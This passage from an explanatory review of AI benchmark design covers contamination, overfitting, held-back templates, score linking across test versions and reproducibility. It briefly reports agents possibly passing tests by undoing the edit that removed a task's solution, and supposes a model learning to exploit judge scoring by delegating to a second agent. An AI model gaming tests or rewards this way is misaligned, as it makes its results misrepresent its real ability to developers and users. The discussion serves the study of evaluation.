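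*REAP* acknowledges that a tool for displaying local edits may show the agent how Meta removed the original solution to set up the task. The agent could then pass the tests by undoing that edit. *REAP* does not report how often this happened, although a search of the agents' recorded tool calls could provide a figure.

*REAP* relies on two defences against leaks into training data, which are keeping Meta's code private and regularly replacing old tasks with ones newer than the models' training data. Privacy is a good reason to expect little contamination in the five models Meta tested, because they all came from other companies. It would offer less protection if Meta tested a model it had trained on its own code. *REAP* does not measure the effect of either defence.

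### Conversations that may also be training data

A company that builds tests from its users' conversations may also train its models on them. The ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation came from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, so the model being tested may have been trained on some of the conversations it has to continue. It could behave differently in those than in new ones.

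Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies to older and newer conversations, which puts a rough limit on this effect. GPT-5.4 may have trained on the older conversations, from GPT-5.2's time, but not on the newer ones, from after its own release. Its rates of misbehaviour on the two sets differed by a factor of no more than about 2.5. People may also have used the two models differently, which could have increased the difference or hidden part of it.

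Williams and colleagues later concluded that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations, because usage changes over time. Recent conversations would also have had less time to enter a new model's training data.

TraceDance has a similar weakness. Min and colleagues do not release their traces, so models from other companies are unlikely to have trained on them. But most of the items come from sessions with ByteDance's Doubao Seed models, and one of the tested models is a newer Doubao model. Min and colleagues found that, relative to the other eight models, its pass rate was 0.9 points lower on items from Doubao sessions than on the rest, with a margin of error of about two points either way.

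They were looking for a disadvantage, but the result also makes a large advantage on the Doubao items unlikely. It can't rule out contamination, because the remaining items come from the same collection of sessions. If ByteDance had trained the model on the whole collection, both groups of items would be contaminated.

### Do fresh items lower scores?

LiveCodeBench, which regularly adds new problems from programming competitions, allows a more direct test. Researchers know when each problem appeared, so they can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on the later problems.

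A model may score lower on problems published after its training cutoff because it memorised earlier ones, or because the later problems are harder. Comparing models with different cutoffs helps separate these explanations. Suppose a model with a January cutoff scores 50% on problems from spring and 44% on problems from autumn. Its training data included neither set, so the autumn problems were probably harder. If a model with a June cutoff scores 62% and 50% on the same problems, its drop is 12 points instead of 6, and the extra 6 points may come from training on the spring problems.

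*Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems, published between May 2023 and March 2024, so that the original solutions still worked. On the reworded versions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did clearly worse on problems published after their cutoffs. If the later problems had required harder algorithms, that gap should have remained, so the models had probably memorised some of the original wording.

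The result also shows that when a language model writes or rewords test questions, a steady score across the cutoff doesn't prove that the underlying material was new to the model being tested. In this experiment, the reworded problems still drew on material from before the cutoff, but comparing scores from before and after the cutoff no longer revealed this.

Rewording test items doesn't reliably remove the benefit of contamination either. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tested 16 ways of rewriting items without changing their meaning, using models deliberately contaminated with items from five benchmarks. Small edits, such as changing the syntax or adding irrelevant context, gave no more protection than leaving the items alone. More substantial rewriting worked better, but no method was significantly better than the original wording on all five benchmarks. All the methods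 worked less well when the contamination was heavier.

GPT-4 may have been exposed to LiveCodeBench less than this, or o4-mini's rewriting may have been more thorough. EMemBench also rewords its questions, partly to discourage memorisation, but these results suggest that most of its protection must come from the new facts in each trace.

*Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) found stronger protection. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, on CRUXEval, a set of questions about what short programs do, then tested it on the original questions and on automatically altered versions. The trained model scored lower on the altered questions, and with one method of altering them, the training made almost no difference to its score. This measures resistance directly, but only for one small model trained on the original questions. A model trained on the altered questions might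 have done better.

New tasks can quickly lose their protection against memorisation and overfitting once they are public. MaxxBench slightly changes the requirements or starting code of tasks from DeepSWE, the hand-written coding benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested two recent models on 89 tasks in both forms. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

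The paper treats the drops as evidence of overfitting, but some of the modified tasks may also be harder, as some of the new questions in GSM-Symbolic were. The paper's stronger evidence is that some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. CropChat, whose tasks come from recorded sessions on public software projects, is now exposed to the same risk.

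### Training on a generator's output

Developers can use the same program to generate unlimited questions for both testing and training. They already train models on generated tasks, and *REASONING GYM* (2025) provides a collection of these tasks for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

Min and colleagues suggest using TraceDance to improve models by finding a model's weaknesses and checking whether the next version has overcome them, but they leave testing this to future work. *REAP* suggests that Harvest's tests could supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. However, Harvest has only hundreds of tasks so far, and such training typically needs thousands.

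Training on generated items can teach a model something useful, but it is hard to tell how much. In *The Tasteful Agent*, a model trained on some of the questions also improved on questions from other tasks, whose answers it couldn't have memorised. But the same procedure produced and filtered both sets of questions, so the model may have learned to recognise how these questions work as well as to judge better.

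Training on a benchmark's practice questions creates a similar difficulty. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports running one stage of an open language model's training twice, once with benchmark material in the data and once without. Removing the material substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading test DROP, but not on others. The removed material included more than 60,000 of DROP's training examples as well as its test items, so the lower DROP score may reflect less memorisation of answers or less useful practice.

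A model can also learn to exploit the scoring. In Min and colleagues' results, responses that began by starting a second agent passed 55.3% of the time, compared with 31.5% for other responses to the same 170 items. Delegating may have been the right choice in many of those cases. But if developers rewarded a model according to the judges' scores, it might learn to delegate even when this doesn't help. TraceDance grades only one turn, so the second agent's work would never be graded. Building items from newer traces wouldn't solve this, because the same judges would still favour delegation.

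### Holding back more than items

To detect this kind of overfitting, evaluators have to keep some question types out of training entirely. If a developer trains a model on questions from all 39 of EMemBench's text-game templates, a test on new traces partly measures how well the model has learned the templates. Training on 29 templates and testing on the other 10 would be fairer.

Evaluators must also hold back templates that are different enough from the others. Two EMemBench templates produce questions about what the agent did a certain number of steps after either first obtaining an item or first mentioning a word in its reasoning. Practising one prepares a model well for the other, so evaluators should hold back both, or even all the multi-hop questions. Holding back some games would show whether the model has learned to remember events in general or only in familiar games.

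With TraceDance, evaluators could keep some behaviours out of training and use them only for testing. For example, a developer might train a model not to repeat failed commands, then test whether it reads the log after a background job fails. Using different judges for the final test would also help to reveal habits that score well only with the judges used in training.

Evaluators can split a benchmark built from real work by date, for example by allowing training on sessions up to June and testing on sessions from July. This keeps the July solutions out of the training data, but the same programmers may ask for similar changes to the same code in both periods. Holding back entire projects as well would better show how the model performs on unfamiliar work.

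Held-back material also wears out if a team repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of a model.

### Measuring resistance

EMemBench, Harvest and TraceDance do not measure how well their tests resist contamination or overfitting. Deployment Simulation comes closest, because OpenAI compares the method's forecasts with what happens after release.

| System | What is new | What a model may already know | Evidence of resistance |
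|---|---|---|---|
| EMemBench | The agent's run and the answers | The games, templates and published seeds | Inferred from the design |
| Harvest | Recent requests and code changes | Similar code, or a solution found with a tool | Inferred from private code and regular updates |
| TraceDance | Situations from private sessions | The behaviours and, for some models, perhaps the sessions | None beyond the privacy of the traces |
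| Deployment Simulation | Recent conversations | Perhaps some of the conversations | Forecasts checked against real use, which would reveal a large error but not its cause |

A controlled experiment could measure resistance to memorisation and overfitting directly. Researchers would take three copies of an open model and give the first no benchmark training. They would train the second on a released set of questions and answers, and the third on many new questions from the generator, with some templates held back. All three would then answer the same questions about the same new traces. The table uses invented scores to show what the results might look like.

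| Copy of the model | Released questions | New traces, familiar templates | New traces, held-back templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benchmark training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trained on released questions | 90% | 55% | 51% |
| Trained on the generator's output | 72% | 72% | 56% |

In this example, memorising the released questions raises the second copy's score on them by 40 points but adds only 5 points on new traces, so new traces remove most of the benefit. The third copy gains 22 points on new traces with familiar templates but only 6 points with held-back templates. The 16-point difference comes from practice on particular templates, and new traces don't prevent that gain. Repeating the test without the traces would show how much each copy could answer from rules and guesses.

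The copies should also go through the same later training before the test, because testing them too early could miss an effect that appears in the finished product. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared pairs of small Qwen2.5 models that differed only in whether they had seen test items. The contaminated models' advantage seemed to fade as general training continued, but further training for specific tasks brought it back. The gap then exceeded 2% in all but one case and reached 4% for the smallest model.

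Detecting such small gaps takes many questions. If two models each answer a separate set of 1,200 independent questions and score near 50%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Using around 5,000 questions per model would reduce this to 1 point, and giving both models the same questions would usually reduce it further. A generator can supply that many questions, but questions about the same run are not fully independent, so the researchers would also need many runs.

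The testing would not take much compute. Li and colleagues needed about 20 GPU-hours to run Qwen3-32B through all 15 text games and their questions, and much of the playing can be skipped if the copies share the same traces. The control without traces would take even less compute, because the model would only have to answer the questions.

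## How can scores be compared when the questions change?

Suppose a benchmark gets new items every few months. Model A scored 60% on January's items and 50% on June's. Model B came out later and answered only June's, scoring 55%. B leads by five points on the June items, the only ones both models answered, but a leaderboard of best scores would put A ahead, 60% to 55%.

A's two scores can also be used to estimate what B would have scored in January. If A's score fell only because June's items are harder, and they are equally harder for B, B would have scored about 65%. That estimate is too high if A's January score came partly from memorised answers that B had not memorised. A's drop could also be due to chance. If each version had 200 items, the 95% margin of error on a 10-point drop would be about 10 points either way.

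In trace-based benchmarks, the questions change with every new batch of traces, or with every run if each agent answers questions about its own traces.

### Linking two versions of a test

Exam boards also replace their questions and still need to compare results across years. They use anchors, which are items or test-takers that two versions of a test share, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains. In the example above, model A is the anchor.

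Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, uses anchors to put both versions on one scale. It gives each test-taker an ability θ. Each item gets a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. (*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same idea to the consistency of LLM judges.) In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

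P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. With a = 1, the chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

Suppose June's version keeps 30 of January's items and adds 100 new ones. Model C took the January version and got 60% of the 30 shared items right. Model D took the June version and got 70% of the shared items and 50% of the new ones. To keep the sums short, let a = 1 and let the items within each group be equally hard. The difference in ability is then

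ln(0.7 / 0.3) − ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44

D scored 50% on the new items, so their difficulty equals D's ability. C's ability is 0.44 lower, so C should get about 39% of the new items right, although nobody has tested it on them.

This works only if the shared items were as hard for D as for C. If D had seen some of them in training and would otherwise have scored 60%, the two models would be equally able and C's estimate should have been 50%. Anchor items have to stay in use for a long time, so they have more time to leak. Benchmark makers therefore have to accept some older questions to make scores comparable, or keep the anchors secret.

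Anchors can also become too easy. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows that items are most informative when their difficulty is close to the model's ability. Items that suited the models of two years ago may therefore reveal little about a model that solves nearly all of them.

The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which can be a poor fit. In Lv and colleagues' RealClawBench tests, Gemma 4 31B solved 25.1% of the file-creation tasks and 56.1% of the tasks about querying data or code, while GPT-5.5 solved 70.2% and 64.4%. If the next release had more querying tasks and fewer file-creation tasks, Gemma's score would rise and GPT-5.5's would fall, though neither model had changed.

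Without anchors, there may be no way to link scores from different sets of questions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that estimates of general ability from the first and second versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard are not comparable. It suggests that Big Bench, a collection of tasks that is partly comparable across the two versions, might be used to link them.

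### How many shared models a link needs

Using models as anchors avoids reusing any items, but it requires more models than most benchmarks have. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Seven AI systems had results on both version 1.0 of METR's test and its revision, version 1.1.

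Costa compared the new time horizons with the old on logarithmic scales and found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The slope would be 1 if the revision had multiplied every system's time horizon by the same factor. At a slope of 1.21, two systems that differed eightfold on the old version would differ about twelvefold on the new one, so a single conversion factor would be wrong for the weakest and strongest systems. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.13 to 1.28.

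Seven systems are too few to establish whether the slope is 1. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems, if their scores were as noisy and as spread out as those of these seven. Choosing systems from across the whole range of scores could reduce that number.

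The result also depends on the scale. Six systems had scores on both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 on the log-odds scale used in item response theory, 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with logarithms of the percentages. An analyst could therefore report either a simple shift or a large distortion from the same twelve scores. Because MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, Costa treats this comparison as a stress test, not a link between two forms of one test.

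### Same rules, different games

EMemBench bases each agent's questions on that agent's own playthrough, so agents don't get the same questions. Li and colleagues therefore keep everything else constant. All agents play the same games with the same random seeds, and the generator uses the same templates and the same limit on each kind of question. One agent's questions may be about a forest and another's about a mine, but the mix of counting, ordering and simple recall is similar.

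Li and colleagues repeated the test with different seeds to measure how much luck still affects the scores. The standard deviation of accuracy on the text games was 3.6 points for GPT-5.1 and 2.0 for Qwen3-32B. On Crafter, it was 4.5 for GPT-5.1 and 1.2 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Li and colleagues consider this variation limited because all four figures are below 5 points (0.05 on their scale).

That is small enough to separate some systems but not others. GPT-5.1's scores in the five Crafter worlds ranged from 38.3% to 50.8%. Averaging the five reduces the standard error to about 2 points, so GPT-5.1's lead over Qwen3-VL-32B (43.8% to 35.2%) is clear, but its lead over GPT-5.1 with the memory software A-MEM (42.1%) is not. The main text-game results come from a single seed, and the top six of the 12 systems are within 3.1 points of one another. If the standard deviations for text games apply to averages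 over all 15 games, the results don't reliably rank those six.

Agents' runs also differ in length, and longer runs gave lower scores. With Mem0, average accuracy was 44.4% on runs that ended before the 200-step limit and 29.2% on runs that reached it. Average accuracy fell from 56.9% to 46.9% with LangMem and from 52.6% to 47.5% with A-MEM. An agent that dies early could therefore score better on memory than one that survives. However, few runs ended early, and the published correlation and p-value for Mem0 are consistent with a sample of only seven data points. Games that tend to end early may also produce easier questions for other reasons.

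Li and colleagues address this problem with a query horizon, which restricts the questions to the first steps of every run, for example "From step 1 to 50, how many times did you enter the kitchen?" The generator recomputes the answers from those steps alone. The table shows overall accuracy with a horizon of 50 steps.

| System | Questions on the whole run | Questions on steps 1–50 |
|---|---|---|
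| Text games, Qwen3-32B with A-MEM | 51.9% | 50.8% |
| Text games, Qwen2.5-32B with A-MEM | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Text games, GPT-5.1 with the log | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Crafter, GPT-5.1 with the log | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Crafter, Qwen3-VL-32B with A-MEM | 36.3% | 48.0% |

The 50-step horizon changed which model led on the text games and almost erased GPT-5.1's lead on Crafter. Most of Qwen3-VL-32B's gain came from questions about single facts, patterns and space, which are easier over a short stretch. Unanswerable questions became slightly harder for it. The horizon therefore makes run lengths equal but also tests a somewhat different ability. The runs can still differ in content, since two agents can do quite different things in their first 50 steps.

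### Giving every agent the same trace

Controlled-exposure evaluation removes that difference. Every system answered the same questions about GPT-4.1's runs, with one run per text game. GPT-4.1 wasn't tested, so no model had the advantage of reading its own run.

The memory methods' relative positions changed. GPT-5.1 with the log in its prompt did better on the frozen traces, while LangMem and A-MEM did relatively better on the agents' own traces. GPT-5.1 with the log and GPT-5.1 with A-MEM were almost tied on their own traces, so this shift should put the version with the log ahead on the frozen ones.

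Li and colleagues attribute this to the different demands of the two settings. A strong model can find the answers in a frozen log by reading it. During play, an agent has to store and organise events as they happen, which is what memory software is for. The explanation is plausible, but the two settings differ in other ways too. An agent with different memory software plays differently and so gets different questions, and there is only one frozen run per game. Having each system answer questions about every other system's run would show whether playing the game matters or whether some runs just produce easier questions. The AMemGym researchers saw a similar change in rankings when they tested memory setups on GPT-4.1's conversations instead of the setups' own.

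Li and colleagues also compared EMemBench with two fixed sets, LongMemEval, which tests memory of chats with an assistant, and LoCoMo, which tests memory of very long conversations. On LongMemEval, a Qwen3 model did best with A-MEM, second best with the full text, and worse with LangMem and Mem0. Qwen3-32B's results on EMemBench's text games have the same order. This is mild evidence that the benchmarks agree, since with four methods the top two would match by chance one time in twelve. The agreement also depends on the model, because on EMemBench Qwen2.5-32B did better with LangMem than with the log.

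Memory software helps with different questions on the two kinds of test. It greatly improved answers to questions about time on LoCoMo, but made Qwen3-32B's answers to such questions worse on EMemBench. The table shows the change in points compared with the same model without memory software. It also includes the other two text-game models, which Li and colleagues left out of this comparison.

| Memory software | LoCoMo | EMemBench, Qwen3-32B | EMemBench, Qwen2.5-32B | EMemBench, GPT-5.1 |
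|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | +34.9 | −13.9 | −12.5 | −0.6 |
| LangMem | +16.7 | −7.1 | +2.3 | +16.0 |
| A-MEM | +31.8 | −11.6 | +5.0 | +8.6 |

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the questions. A LoCoMo question about time usually requires building a timeline from facts stated in conversation, which memory software can look up. An EMemBench question may require knowing which of two events came first in a long series of small steps, and condensed notes tend to lose that order.

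But the full reversal occurs only with Qwen3-32B. The other two models improved with LangMem and A-MEM. Qwen3-32B also scored unusually high on time questions without memory software, at 64.7% compared with 53.2% and 54.1% for the others, so its score had more room to fall. Fixed sets and self-experience tests probably measure different things, but this comparison is weaker evidence of that than it appears from the two columns in Li and colleagues' paper.

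### Snapshots and frozen releases

Benchmarks made from real work can give every model the same tasks, at least for a while. Meta rebuilds Harvest regularly because old changes become impossible to reverse, but it tests all models on one snapshot before moving to the next. Meta mainly uses Harvest to choose between current models or harnesses, so scores don't need to be comparable with those from the previous snapshot.

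Tracking progress over a year is harder, although *REAP* describes comparisons between snapshots as straightforward if some tasks survive from one to the next. The surviving tasks aren't a random sample. They come from code that nobody has edited much since, and they are the oldest tasks, so they have had the most time to leak. They also don't stay exactly the same, because Meta removes the original change from the current version of its codebase each time, so the agent gets an old request with newer code around it.

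Lv and colleagues freeze each release of RealClawBench, give it a version number and publish later releases separately. Each release comes with a record of the period its logs cover, how many sessions each filter removed and how far the mix of work has shifted. To check that the procedure still works on later logs, they reran it with the same rules on sessions from a second period.

| Stage | First period | Later period |
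|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent had tools | 76,155 | 11,638 |
| After removing automatic and system messages | 40,713 | 3,505 |
| After the quality filters | 6,995 | 606 |
| With an outcome that a program could check | 5,260 | 512 |
| Final tasks | 281 | 34 |

Lv and colleagues note that a similar share of the cleaned sessions had checkable outcomes, 12.9% in the first period and 14.6% in the later one. That comparison leaves out the cleaning step, where the periods differed most. Cleaning kept 53% of the first period's sessions but only 30% of the later period's. The types of work were still similar, and the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence between the periods was 0.041. The rerun tested the procedure but didn't test models, so it doesn't show whether the 34 new tasks are as hard as the 281 old ones.

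Lv and colleagues also define a score that could correct for changes in the mix of work. It multiplies a model's pass rate in each category by that category's share of real sessions, then adds the results. Suppose a model solves 70% of file tasks and 50% of repairs in both January and June. If file tasks fall from 60% of the benchmark to 40%, and repairs make up the rest, the model's overall pass rate falls from 62% to 58%. Using January's shares for both releases would keep its score at 62%. The correction wouldn't show whether June's repairs were harder than January's, and with 34 tasks in several categories, each category's pass rate would be very uncertain.

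### Luck in which tasks a benchmark contains

A score from a small set of tasks is only an estimate of how a model would do on all tasks of that kind, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Set of tasks | Number of tasks | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 132 | 58% | ±8.4 points |
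| RealClawBench | 281 | 66% | ±5.5 points |
| RealClawBench, later period | 34 | 60% (assumed) | ±16.5 points |

These margins are wider than necessary when two models are compared on the same tasks, but they apply in full when the tasks change. If one model scores 58% on one Harvest snapshot and another scores 63% on a different snapshot of the same size, the 5-point difference has a margin of about 12 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 750 tasks in each snapshot.

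Meta and Lv and colleagues both ran every model three times on every task. Repeated runs reduce only the luck in the model's own behaviour. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving task i, and the model attempts each of n tasks k times, the variance of its score is

(variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k) / n

Running each task more times shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Suppose a model always solves half of all tasks, never solves 30% and solves the other 20% half the time. On 132 tasks, the margin of error is 8.4 points with one run per task and 7.8 with three. More runs can bring it close to 7.4, but reducing it further requires more tasks.

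*REAP* reports that the models consistently solved or consistently failed a substantial share of Harvest's tasks, and that results on a smaller share varied between runs, so Harvest is probably similar to this example. The published ranges show only the lowest and highest of three runs on the same 132 tasks, so they understate the uncertainty about Meta's work in general.

The margin of error grows further when questions are related. GPT-5.1 and Qwen2.5-32B each answered roughly 1,200 questions about the text games, but those questions came from only 15 runs. Qwen2.5-32B's margin would be about 2.7 points if the questions were independent, but its scores for the separate games imply a margin of about 3.5 points.

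### What outsiders can repeat

A published score is easier to trust if others can rerun the test. The four projects below differ greatly in what they let others rerun.

| Project | What outsiders get | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMemBench | Generator, game settings, frozen traces and their questions | Repeat the test, change the templates or make new questions | Nothing important, if the tested models are still available |
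| RealClawBench | Cleaned tasks, workspaces and verifiers | Test new models on the frozen release | Check the filtering, or build the next release from the same source |
| Harvest | The method, the classifiers' prompts and the rules for human reviewers | Build a similar benchmark from their own code | Check Meta's scores |
| TraceDance | A description of the system, its settings and shortened prompts | Build similar tests from their own logs | Rebuild the published benchmarks |

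Most of the differences in what can be released come from privacy. Li and colleagues can release everything because a record of someone playing Zork contains nothing confidential. But a work session can include passwords, customers' names and a company's code. Meta can't publish Harvest because its tasks contain Meta's source code. Min and colleagues don't release TraceDance's sessions, even with identifying details removed.

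RealClawBench shows how much effort a partial release takes. Its sessions came only from employees of the organisation that ran the system, under its rules for employee data. Lv and colleagues screened them for personal details, passwords, private addresses and confidential files, and removed or replaced what they found. A person reviewed every task. If a task couldn't be made safe without changing its meaning, they rejected it. A final audit of all 281 tasks found no remaining private information.

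That approach suits repeatable tasks better than continuations. A task needs a starting folder and a test of the result, so an invented customer list can often replace the real one. A TraceDance item consists of the record, including everything the user wrote and every file the agent opened. Rewriting enough of it to make it safe could change the decision the item tests. Public collections of conversations such as WildChat avoid the problem, but few contain long work sessions.

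Secrecy makes leaks less likely but also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI's engineers found tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject good solutions, but nobody outside Meta can check Harvest's tests for the same flaw. Even full access to TraceDance's items wouldn't guarantee the same scores, because language models do the grading. Costa notes that the same responses can get different scores if the LLM judge is changed.

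### Keeping part of the test fixed

A benchmark can also combine new tasks with fixed ones. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) describes a test for OpenClaw agents with a main set of 102 tasks that can change over time and a separate set of 68 that stays frozen. People wrote the tasks instead of generating them from traces, but a trace-based benchmark could have the same structure.

Xiao chose the frozen tasks by trying candidates on six models and favouring those that produced different results across models or revealed safety problems. This makes the set useful for telling models apart, but its scores don't estimate success in ordinary work. On average, models solved 66% of the frozen tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 29% all three times.

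The frozen set and the main set may not rank models the same way. Across 29 models, the correlation between the rankings was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.54. That range is consistent with no relationship or a moderate one, so a model's position on the frozen set poorly predicts its position on the main set. A frozen set works as an anchor only if it measures the same ability as the new tasks, which is less likely if it was chosen for a different purpose.

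Xiao also found that frozen tasks don't guarantee comparable scores. Four models attempted the 68 tasks with four versions of OpenClaw released from March to June 2026. One model's score varied by 5.2 points between versions, more than the largest gap between two models on the same version (4.1 points). Across three harnesses, a single model's score varied by up to 7.2 points. Some of this variation is chance, since the highest and lowest of several noisy scores always differ. Even so, a laboratory that updates its harness between January and June could mistake the update's effect for progress in the model.

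The frozen tasks are public, so developers can tune their systems to them. Xiao therefore recommends releasing some tasks late or rotating them, and labelling results from systems that have had access to the tasks. Publishing a hash (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) of each hidden task would let outsiders confirm later that nobody had altered the task.

Benchmark makers who can't spare any tasks as anchors can rerun old models on each new release. This is affordable for tests of RealClawBench's size. One run of all 281 tasks cost $61.87 with GPT-5.5, $46.54 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $1.35 with Gemma 4 31B. At GPT-5.5's price, a panel of 25 models, close to the number Costa calculated was needed, would cost about $1,550 per run. The panel should include weak and strong models from several companies, all run on the same version of the harness each time. Scores can't be linked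 across releases through old models that companies have withdrawn or quietly updated, so open models, which anyone can store, are the safest anchors.
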